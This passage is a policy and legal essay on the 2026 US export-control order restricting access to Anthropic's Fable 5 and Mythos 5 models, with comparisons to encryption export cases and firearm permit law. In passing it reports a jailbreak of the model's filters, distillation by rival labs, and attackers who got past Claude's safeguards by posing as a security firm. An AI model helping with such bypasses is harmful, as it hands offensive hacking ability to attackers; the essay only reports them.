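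The letter restricts access to the models, which is the hardest kind of control to defend. Users send and receive text without seeing the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no code or technology. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring foreign remote access under export law. The bill would have had little point if the law already covered such access. In November 2026 BIS narrowed its old position through a published rule. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing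 Capabilities* (2026), the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China.

Commerce's best answer is the risk of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, access gradually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The analogy is legally sound, though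 distillation may well be the more serious leak. But distillation takes a great many queries, which a provider can look for and limit, so it does not justify barring a lone developer who asks for help with a bug.

### Was the order justified?

Even if the order stretched the law, it responded to a real danger. Mythos 5 has the kind of hacking ability that led Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from general release, and Fable 5 is the same model with filters. A jailbreak that fully bypassed the filters would have given that ability to anyone with an account. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

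In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI policy, describes two standards the government might apply. It could restrict only models that add to what adversaries can already do, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if rival products have it too. He thinks critics underrate the broader standard, because "you can't un-export a capability" once it has spread. A government that waits for proof may act too late, whereas it can reverse a pause of a few weeks. This is the most persuasive defence of the order, and it would justify a short suspension while experts examined the evidence.

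The evidence behind the order proved weak. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but its rivals could easily repeat the tests. If the results are right, foreign spies could get everything the order denied them from a Chinese company.

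The government also did not restrict GPT-5.5. Cody notes that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded more often. That difference is a reason to treat Mythos more cautiously than GPT-5.5, but it would justify restricting Fable 5 only if the jailbreak had exposed Mythos's full abilities, which Anthropic denies.

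The shutdown hurt cyber defenders. More than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction could delay fixes for flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

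Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction. Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to worry.

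### Nationality, secrecy and the exemptions

The simplest rights objection is that the order restricted people by nationality. Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of a few countries, but the order treated a British safety tester or a Canadian programmer the same way as a Chinese intelligence officer, and it did not restrict American criminals. The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

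American constitutional law offers little help to most of the people affected. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Foreign nationals living in the US and Americans who lost access to the models are in a stronger position, but they would still have to show that using Claude is protected activity. International human rights law is broader, since Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom of expression "regardless of frontiers". An order aimed at particular intelligence services might well pass the article's necessity test, but a ban on all foreigners seems much less likely to.

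The lack of any published finding or hearing is a stronger objection, because it holds even if the ban was sensible. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B) sets out for identifying an emerging technology.

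Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He may be right about the procedure, but it means that officials can bar everyone outside the United States from a product with less internal review than they would give an ordinary export licence.

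The users had no part in the process. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but the people he was excluding had no way to seek one and no published standard they could have used to argue their case. In an emergency, a government can reasonably act first if it explains itself later, but here the explanation came mostly from Anthropic and anonymous officials.

Opponents also looked for an exemption in export law itself, whose treatment of published code was already disputed in the encryption cases of the 1990s. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published software, and Harvard Law Review describes this as a plausible exemption for Anthropic. But the exclusion fits an open-weight model much better than Fable 5, which anybody could use by opening an account but could not obtain a copy of.

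Another exemption, the Berman Amendment, bars the president from using emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the amendment arguably covers Fable 5 and its outputs. But it limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and Lutnick relied on a different statute. The amendment also mainly protects works that already exist, whereas Claude writes each reply on request. The argument would matter far more if a future government tried to impose the same ban through economic sanctions.

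### The Legion lawsuit

The only known court challenge by a user came from Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, naming Lutnick among the defendants.

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its work. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises its argument that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies must act. Legion also invoked the exemption for informational materials. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.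 The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", on the grounds that a start-up cannot recover a competitive position lost during a suspension.

Legion's best argument was that remote access is not an export, because a judge could accept that without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. Legion still faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual provisions for judicial review. It would probably have had to show that Lutnick exceeded his powers under the Act, not just that he used them badly.

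Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on these arguments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, quotes its lawyer's objection that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal leaves the legal question open, and Commerce could send the same kind of letter again.

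### OpenAI's restriction by request

OpenAI restricted access to a model in the same weeks without receiving any such order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of customers, at the administration's request. It called this a short-term step and expected wider release within weeks. An Associated Press story published by Newsday described these customers as government-approved. OpenAI made a weaker claim in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The arrangement resembled Mill's register if OpenAI merely told officials who its customers were, but it was a permit system if officials could reject customers.

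President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose early users. The letter to Anthropic ten days later made the framework less voluntary in practice. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the framework.

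A customer OpenAI left out would have had a harder case than Legion, which could at least cite a letter signed by Lutnick. Kessler's remark might help prove a threat under *Vullo*, but the government was evidently concerned about hacking rather than anyone's views. Such informal restrictions are therefore much harder to challenge than formal ones, even when they exclude the same people.

### The missing identity system

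Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners, but Americans lost the models too, because Anthropic could not tell which customers the letter covered. This is an argument for building an identity system, since citizens and permanent residents could have kept Fable 5 throughout if Anthropic had held reliable records of nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users.

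But a nationality check burdens everyone, because citizens and permanent residents have to prove their status too. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling. To keep it, each of them would have had to produce a passport or residence papers. The check would have been easier for spies to pass than for ordinary users, since a state agency can borrow or forge an identity. In the 2025 campaign that Cody describes, the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a legitimate security firm.

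An identity system would also have made the order much easier to keep in force. The executives, the members of Congress and Legion all had reason to object, partly because the shutdown hit American businesses. If the order had cut off only foreigners, the pressure to restore access would probably have been weaker and the ban might have lasted longer. People who think nationality is a bad criterion therefore have reason to be wary of a system that makes it easy to apply.

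The outcome of the dispute suggests that neither checking users' nationality nor shutting the models down was necessary. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocked the worrying behaviour for users of every nationality. For Mythos 5, which is more dangerous and justifies vetting, officials dropped nationality as the test for individual users within two weeks. They approved a list of organisations instead and let those organisations' foreign employees use the model.

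## Encryption export controls and the rule against licensing speech

US officials applied export law to software that people get over the internet before Lutnick did. In the 1990s the government required a licence to send strong encryption abroad, and it counted posting a program online as sending it abroad. Programmers and professors who needed those licences sued, arguing that the government was making them ask permission to speak. Opponents of AI licensing now cite their cases under the slogan "code is speech". Several courts accepted that code can be speech, but they left governments room to regulate it for what it does, and none of them ruled on the rights of a person who only uses a program.

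### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. Mostly governments and armies studied encryption until the 1970s, when universities and companies took it up. This alarmed American intelligence agencies, which relied on reading foreign messages.

The Arms Export Control Act let the president list weapons and related goods that nobody could export without a licence. The State Department kept this list, called the US Munitions List, which included tanks, body armour, radar and cryptographic software. Some of its entries appear in the District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

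The licensing requirement applied to exporters. An American could use an encryption program of any strength in the United States without a licence, but needed one to send the same program to a colleague in Paris. Showing the code to a foreign national in Chicago could also count as an export, as it can under today's deemed-export rule. So could putting it on a website, unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out.

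In November 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. His order explained that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might convey, according to the Northern District of California's decision in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). The move did little to loosen the controls, because Commerce denied encryption all its usual exemptions for software that was already public, came from fundamental research or was available from foreign suppliers. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Exporters needed a licence for code on a disk but not for the same code printed on paper.

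### What a 40-bit key was worth

Software companies wanted to sell their products worldwide without seeking a licence for every customer. The State Department offered a quicker route for mass-market programs that met certain criteria, which in practice came to mean a key of no more than 40 bits. People called such products "export-grade". Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

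A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length in the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 2¹⁶ (65,536) times as many.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost about $250,000. The machine could have tried every 56-bit key in about nine days. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, so trying every 40-bit key at that speed would take about 12 seconds, whereas trying every 128-bit key would take more than 100 billion billion years. The machine worked only on DES, and export products mostly used other ciphers, so an attacker would have needed different hardware to match that speed. But attackers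 hardly needed special hardware for 40-bit keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez had broken a message from Netscape's export version in about eight days, mostly on idle office computers.

Export-grade encryption was an early form of tiered access. From 1997, approved banks could obtain special certificates that made a foreign customer's browser switch to 128-bit keys. A bank in Frankfurt could therefore offer its customers strong encryption through an American browser, but a human rights group there could not.

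The controls probably made foreign messages easier for intelligence agencies to read for several years, though the evidence for that would be secret. Most people never change the settings on their software, so weak default encryption exposed a great many of these messages. The controls did much less to stop people who wanted strong encryption. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, faced a criminal investigation over its publication on the internet, but the program was already abroad. Because printed code needed no licence, PGP's supporters later published a new version as a set of books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into working software.

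After the government relaxed its rules in 2000, many browsers and websites kept supporting the export-grade settings for years so that old software could still connect. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks that let someone able to interfere with a connection downgrade it to export-grade encryption and then break it. The attacks also worked against Americans, whose encryption the controls were never meant to weaken. Software makers then removed the old settings.

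An AI company that gives unverified users a restricted model runs less risk of this kind, because it can replace a model on its own servers overnight. The same risk arises if a government requires developers to put a weakness into software that others will copy and build on.

### Why American law distrusts permits to speak

A prior restraint is a ban or permit requirement that applies before speech takes place. A permit requirement keeps the speaker silent until an official is satisfied, whereas a state that can only punish speech afterwards must let the person speak and then persuade a court. Applicants for permits also learn to avoid whatever might annoy the official, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a refusal was honest.

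The leading case on permits, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned films. Maryland required every film to have the approval of its State Board of Censors, which passed those it thought "moral and proper". A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state convicted him, though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a person need not apply for a licence before challenging a licensing scheme that threatens free expression.

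Justice William Brennan's opinion gave practical reasons for distrusting the board. It might respect free expression less than a court would "because the censor's business is to censor". Maryland set no deadline for the board's first decision. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the exhibitor waited four months for a first court ruling and six for a final ruling in its favor. The state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but few exhibitors had enough at stake in one film to sue, so most wrong refusals would have stood.

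The Court did not abolish film boards. It held that a state could require advance submission only with three safeguards:

1. The censor must prove that the film falls outside constitutional protection. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it falls inside.

2. Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor must either issue the licence or go to court to stop the film. Any restraint before the judge rules must be as short as possible.

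3. A court must reach a final decision promptly.

Brennan pointed to a New York procedure against obscene books as a model. It gave the parties a hearing within a day and required the judge to rule within two days after that. Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, would have banned film censors however fast they worked.

Later decisions limited the rule. In 1990 a plurality of the justices concluded that a city did not have to go to court over each license it refused if applicants were likely to sue on their own. In 2002, in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, the Court held that a permit for events in a public park did not need Freedman's procedures, because the city granted it without regard to what people would say. The permit system still needed clear standards and a way for applicants to challenge decisions in court. A government that licensed AI users would surely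 argue that its permits did not depend on content either.

### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption method, while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. The export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because a programmer could easily turn a hash function into an encryption program, and Snuffle showed how. Its human-readable source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

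In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle. The department replied that it was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the code, his instructions in English or even his academic paper. After he sued in 1995, the department said it did not restrict the paper after all.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. When the Commerce Department took over licensing, she struck down its rules too. The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

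Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, objected first to the officials' discretion, since a standard as loose as "national security and foreign policy interests" was little better than none. She also concluded that the rules were close enough to expression for the law on prior restraint to apply, because cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea exactly and let colleagues test it. In her view, it did not matter that they could have used ordinary English. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but that would not justify licensing economics papers that contain them.

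The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly operate a machine. Fletcher answered that people write source code partly for human readers, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. She also rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could override constitutional protection. On that reasoning, she remarked, the Supreme Court should have begun its draft-card burning case by asking whether the fire had kept the protester warm.

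After finding a prior restraint, she applied Freedman. The Commerce Department had 90 days to resolve a license application or refer it to the president, but no deadline applied after a referral. An applicant could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. The rules therefore failed on both time limits and judicial review. A restraint without these safeguards might still have been justified if publication would "directly and immediately" imperil national security, but the government did not argue that it would.

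The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, accepted that Bernstein himself used code to express ideas. But he thought most people who obtained encryption code wanted to use it to keep their messages secret, not to read it. Because the rules targeted that use, he thought Bernstein could challenge them only as they applied to his own work, and could not have them struck down for everyone. This objection is convincing for a program that people download and run without looking at the code, but weak for a professor's four incomplete pages. Fletcher also made clear that much software is not expressive at all.

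The victory lasted less than five months. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case, and their order of 30 September withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before the larger group of judges could decide, Commerce changed its rules to let people put most publicly available encryption source code online if they told the government where it was or sent a copy. By replacing the permit with something close to Mill's register, the government avoided a ruling. Fletcher's opinion is still the fullest judicial argument against licensing code, but it does not bind any court.

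### Regulating code for what it does

Philip Karn had already lost a similar case in Washington. In 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that ends with printed source code. The department told him he could export it freely. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. It rejected his last appeal more than a year later.

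Judge Charles Richey assumed that the diskette was speech but upheld the restriction. He applied intermediate scrutiny because he reasoned that the government objected to what foreign intelligence targets could do with the code, not to any idea in it. Karn argued that the rule achieved nothing because the programs were already available abroad. Richey declined to examine this argument because he considered the president's foreign policy decisions beyond a court's competence. His deference deprived the test of most of its force, since the government needed only to assert that the restriction worked. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had moved to the Commerce Department.

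The Sixth Circuit federal appeals court took a firmer line in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed an export licence. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it included the controlled programs.

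The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. A program's function does not remove that protection, but a judge considers it when weighing the government's reasons. The government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them, questions Richey had declined to examine. The court did not apply this test to Junger because the rules had changed again, so it returned the case to the trial court.

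Courts can treat code as speech and still restrict it, as the film studios' lawsuit over DVDs showed. In 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted an article about DeCSS along with the program itself, which removed the encryption that studios put on DVDs to prevent copying. Corley said that writing about the program without printing it was like running a story about a picture and leaving the picture out. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans the distribution of such tools, and the trial judge barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The judge agreed that the code was speech but found that Congress had targeted its function. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order, even though hundreds of other sites had posted DeCSS.

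The federal law at issue in Corley banned a kind of tool, with exceptions for purposes such as encryption research, but did not require anyone to get a license before publishing. Together, Corley and Junger suggest that a narrow ban on a dangerous function is more likely to survive in court than a broad requirement to get permission first. Government lawyers defending an AI rule would cite Corley, while a challenger would do better citing Junger, which required proof from the government.

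### From publishers of code to users of a service

The slogan that code is speech came back in mid-2026 after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The blog post *the once and future fable 5* accepts that code is technically speech but argues that governments already regulate a lot of speech. A bigger difficulty for opponents of user licensing is that Bernstein, Karn, Junger and Corley were all publishers who wanted to give a program to other people.

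The closest equivalent today is a developer who wants to release an open-weight model, and even that comparison is disputed. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the source-code cases do not extend to model weights, because programmers use source code to explain ideas whereas only machines read weights. Another writer in Lawfare contends that language models have a strong claim to be pure speech because their makers build them out of expression. The first article is closer to the reasoning of Fletcher, who relied on evidence that cryptographers read and discuss one another's code, since nobody reads billions of numerical parameters in that way.

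A person who types questions into Claude is in a position even less like Bernstein's. Fletcher based her ruling on his right to speak, and said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether foreign listeners had a right to hear. Whether a user has a right to receive a chatbot's answer is therefore a separate question, which arises again with age checks. The passage most useful to users is her closing comment that everybody relies on electronic communication and that limits on encryption might infringe ordinary people's privacy and their right to speak anonymously, though she expressly left those issues undecided.

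Users can still draw on Fletcher's reasoning about discretion. A newspaper needs a building permit for a new printing plant, and courts do not treat that as censorship, because officials deal with the paper only occasionally and without reading it. But encryption officials repeatedly examined scientific work. A single identity check at sign-up resembles the building permit. A system in which officials read an applicant's purpose, monitor the conversations and can withdraw access at any moment is much closer to censorship, since it gives them repeated chances to punish views they dislike. Users who depend on the tool would have reason to hold back. Fletcher cited evidence that encryption companies similarly kept quiet about the licensing process because they feared the officials who ran it.

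Nelson's objection is also stronger when a person uses AI to act. Someone who asks a coding agent to break into a test network wants the task done, much as most people who downloaded encryption software wanted secrecy. The comparison is weaker for a user who wants an essay criticised or a theory explained.

Hosting also changes the practical case for a permit. Officials could not have taken Snuffle back once Bernstein published it, so the government had some reason to require approval first. An AI company can monitor its own servers for misuse and close the accounts responsible, so a government has less need to approve each user in advance. But hosting also makes a permit easier to enforce. Europeans could scan encryption code from a printed book, but they can't copy a hosted model such as Mythos 5 that way. Karn's complaint that the restriction was futile therefore has less force against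 a rule for a hosted model, unless an open-weight model can do the same work.

### Safeguards without settling the speech question

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Under Freedman's model, officials would have to publish their criteria, decide by a fixed date, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal to a judge, who would have to rule quickly.

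The scheme is attractive because it would hold up whether or not courts eventually treat model weights as speech. The licence would already have the safeguards needed if they do, and the developer would get a fair hearing either way, though this would mean some extra work for officials.

Critics could object that films and weights carry different risks. A court that wrongly allows a film does limited harm, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, and a short deadline might force a decision before testers understand the model. Freedman partly answers this objection, because officials who run out of time can, instead of approving the release, ask a judge for a brief order that keeps things as they are. It does not settle how much danger they must then prove. If the judge required direct and immediate damage to national security, the government would almost always lose, since harm from a general-purpose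 model usually depends on what a later user does with it. If the judge deferred to the government as Richey did, the hearing would be a formality. Junger's test, which requires the government to show a real harm and a rule that reduces it, seems the most workable of the three.

Vagle writes about weights, but the same safeguards could apply to a state permit for users. The broader the permit, the harder they would be to provide. An office that vetted a few thousand security firms for an exploit-writing tool could give reasons within weeks and defend its refusals in court. An office that licensed everyone who wanted a chatbot would face millions of applicants, and a refused student would have even less reason to sue than a Baltimore cinema with one banned film. The refusals would stand because nobody contested them, which was Brennan's complaint about Maryland. A government that wanted the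 broad permit would have to fund an enormous appeals system or do without the safeguards.

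## Firearm permits

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms", yet Maryland requires most residents to get a licence before buying a handgun, and a federal appeals court upheld that requirement in 2024. This makes firearms a difficult case for anyone who argues that access to AI is too important to depend on a permit, since few freedoms have clearer constitutional protection than the right to bear arms. But the Supreme Court has also struck down a gun permit, for a reason directly relevant to how a government might license AI users.

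### From Heller to Bruen

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down Washington's ban on keeping a handgun at home, holding for the first time that the Second Amendment protects individuals who have no connection with a militia. Dick Heller's lawyer told the justices that his client could accept a licensing requirement if the city did not enforce it arbitrarily, so the Court ordered the city to issue Heller a licence without deciding whether it could require one. The Court also said that the right has limits, and called bans on gun possession by felons "presumptively lawful".

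New York gave its officials far more control. Anyone who wanted to carry a gun in public for self-defence had to show "proper cause", which the state's courts took to mean a greater need than other people had. A nurse who walked home through a dangerous district at night would probably fail, because her neighbours faced the same danger. Lawyers call this a may-issue permit because officials may refuse someone who meets every fixed requirement, whereas they must grant a shall-issue permit to anyone who does.

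The Supreme Court struck down New York's rule by six votes to three in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), and told lower courts to stop judging gun laws by the levels of scrutiny they use for speech. If the Second Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that its rule fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms, even if it can prove that the rule saves lives.

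The justices dealt with other states' permits in a footnote, which the Fourth Circuit's *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Wes Moore* (2024) quotes at length. They wrote that nothing in their analysis cast doubt on the shall-issue systems of 43 states, which often require a background check or a safety course and guide officials by "narrow, objective, and definite standards". But they warned that any permit scheme could be "put toward abusive ends", and left room for challenges where long waits or exorbitant fees deny ordinary citizens their right, without giving figures for either. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, asked whether a lengthy wait meant weeks, months or years. Courts have since ruled only on short waits, as when the federal appeals court for Texas held that ten days was not too long.

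The footnote's standard comes from cases about speech and religion. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court threw out a civil rights minister's conviction for marching without a permit, because the city could refuse permits in the name of "morals or convenience". In *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940), it had rejected a law that let an official decide whether a cause was truly religious before its followers could ask strangers for money. In the Ninth Circuit's *Yukutake v. Lopez* (2025), Judge Daniel Collins read the footnote as an application of First Amendment permit law to guns. Because the distinction between fixed criteria and open discretion is older than the gun cases, it is easier to carry over to AI.

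In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court voted 8–1 to uphold a federal law that disarms people under domestic violence restraining orders. It reasoned that the country had long disarmed individuals who clearly threatened others, and that a modern law need only follow the same principle, not copy an eighteenth-century statute. Zackey Rahimi lost his guns after a Texas court found him a danger to his former girlfriend. His case resembles the personal restriction Mill accepted for a violent drunk. A licence is harder to justify because everyone must pass the check, including people who have done nothing wrong.

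### Maryland's handgun licence

Applicants for a Maryland licence must be at least 21, live in the state, take a safety course of at least four hours, give their fingerprints and pay $50. The state police must issue the licence within 30 days to anyone who qualifies, and it lasts ten years. Each purchase then goes through an older procedure, which requires a $10 fee, another background check and a seven-day wait.

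A three-judge panel struck the licence down in 2023. Their opinion described "a long and winding path" to a handgun, according to Maryland Matters' *Federal appeals court finds Maryland handgun qualification law unconstitutional*. The full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, set that decision aside and upheld the licence by 14 votes to 2 in August 2024.

The challengers argued that any delay infringes the right. The majority replied that the Supreme Court had approved background checks and safety courses, and that both take time. The challengers also called the 30-day limit too long, but the record showed that in early 2018 no completed application had been waiting more than 15 days, and the police had processed some within 24 hours. They called the second background check redundant, but only the licence check requires fingerprints. Maryland's legislators had heard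 that federal investigators used counterfeit driving licences to buy guns in five states that did not take fingerprints. An AI provider that relied on a photographed identity card would be open to the same kind of fraud, and adding a live selfie would only partly prevent it.

The court left the complaints of two individual plaintiffs undecided. The cost had discouraged one woman from applying, and another could not finish the course because a disability made it hard for her to sit for long. Their lawyers had not argued that the fee was exorbitant or the course abusive. The challengers also pointed out that people start thousands of applications every year and never submit them. The court answered that the figures did not show why, since some applicants may have been ineligible and others may have changed their minds. A licensing law can therefore deter many eligible people and still be upheld,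 because challengers to the whole law must show that it would be invalid in every circumstance. A disabled applicant who asks only for an exemption has a much better chance.

The judges who upheld the licence disagreed about why. The majority held that a shall-issue licence generally does not "infringe" the right, so Maryland had no need to prove a historical tradition. Judge Allison Rushing and two colleagues thought this was wrong, because nobody can keep a gun without first acquiring it. They upheld the licence because it served the same purpose as old laws disarming dangerous people. Rushing conceded that a permit temporarily stops "a much wider swath of people" than those laws did. The dissenters called the majority's reading of the amendment "contrived", The Banner reported.

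Rushing's account is more convincing. A rule that forbids a purchase until the state approves it plainly restricts the purchase, and the question is whether the state can justify the restriction. The Supreme Court likewise acknowledged the burden in the Texas age-check case. A government defending an AI licence would much prefer the majority's approach in the firearm case, because it would have to justify the licence only if applicants showed that it effectively shut them out.

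### Rulings since 2025

Courts have mostly followed the footnote in *Bruen*. In *People v. Thompson* (2025), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Tyshon Thompson, who had been sentenced to 30 months in prison for keeping a loaded handgun in his car without a carry licence. The court held that *Bruen* had already declared shall-issue permits constitutional. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Supreme Court of Illinois Holds Shall-Issue Gun Control Regime Per Se Constitutional* (2026), replies that the footnote is probably dictum, a remark that the US Supreme Court did not need for its decision and that does not bind later judges.

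The comment also notes that may-issue permits, which officials can deny at their discretion, first appeared in the late nineteenth century, and shall-issue permits only in the 1960s. If age decided the matter, may-issue permits would have the stronger claim. The preference for objective criteria makes more sense as distrust of officials than as a lesson from history, and that distrust applies to any permit.

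Some shall-issue permit systems also leave room for judgment. Illinois police may object to applicants whom they reasonably suspect of being dangerous, and the state's highest court accepted this as consistent with the footnote. A similar power would address the fear among AI companies that criminals will learn to satisfy a checklist. An official could refuse a suspicious applicant, but would have to cite evidence of danger.

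Maui Now's *Ninth Circuit upholds Hawaiʻi firearm licensing requirements* (2026) reports that the court upheld two of Hawaii's rules in September 2026. Buyers must use a handgun permit within 30 days and take certain newly acquired guns to a police station for inspection. The vote was six to five, according to Clark's *New: 9th Circuit Upholds Hawaii Handgun Permit Deadline* (2026). Even unsuccessful challenges can make a permit less burdensome. The deadline was ten days when the lawsuit began. Bloomberg Law's *Hawaii’s Handgun Regulations Scrutinized by En Banc 9th Circuit* (2026) notes that legislators later lengthened it, and the state's lawyer then argued that 30 days was no meaningful constraint.

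Other rulings have favoured the challengers. In November 2026 the Second Circuit revived part of a lawsuit against New York City's handgun restrictions (Edwards, 2026, *NYC's Handgun Restrictions Take a Hit in Second Circuit Ruling*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court had ruled six to three against a Hawaii rule that barred licence holders from taking guns into shops and other private property open to the public without the owner's express permission (Cat Outdoors, *The Ninth Circuit Just Put a Stake in Hawaii’s ‘Vampire Rule’*). A state that must issue a permit can still try to make it nearly useless. An AI licence would raise the same worry if the licensor had to admit every qualified user but could then forbid most of what they wanted to do.

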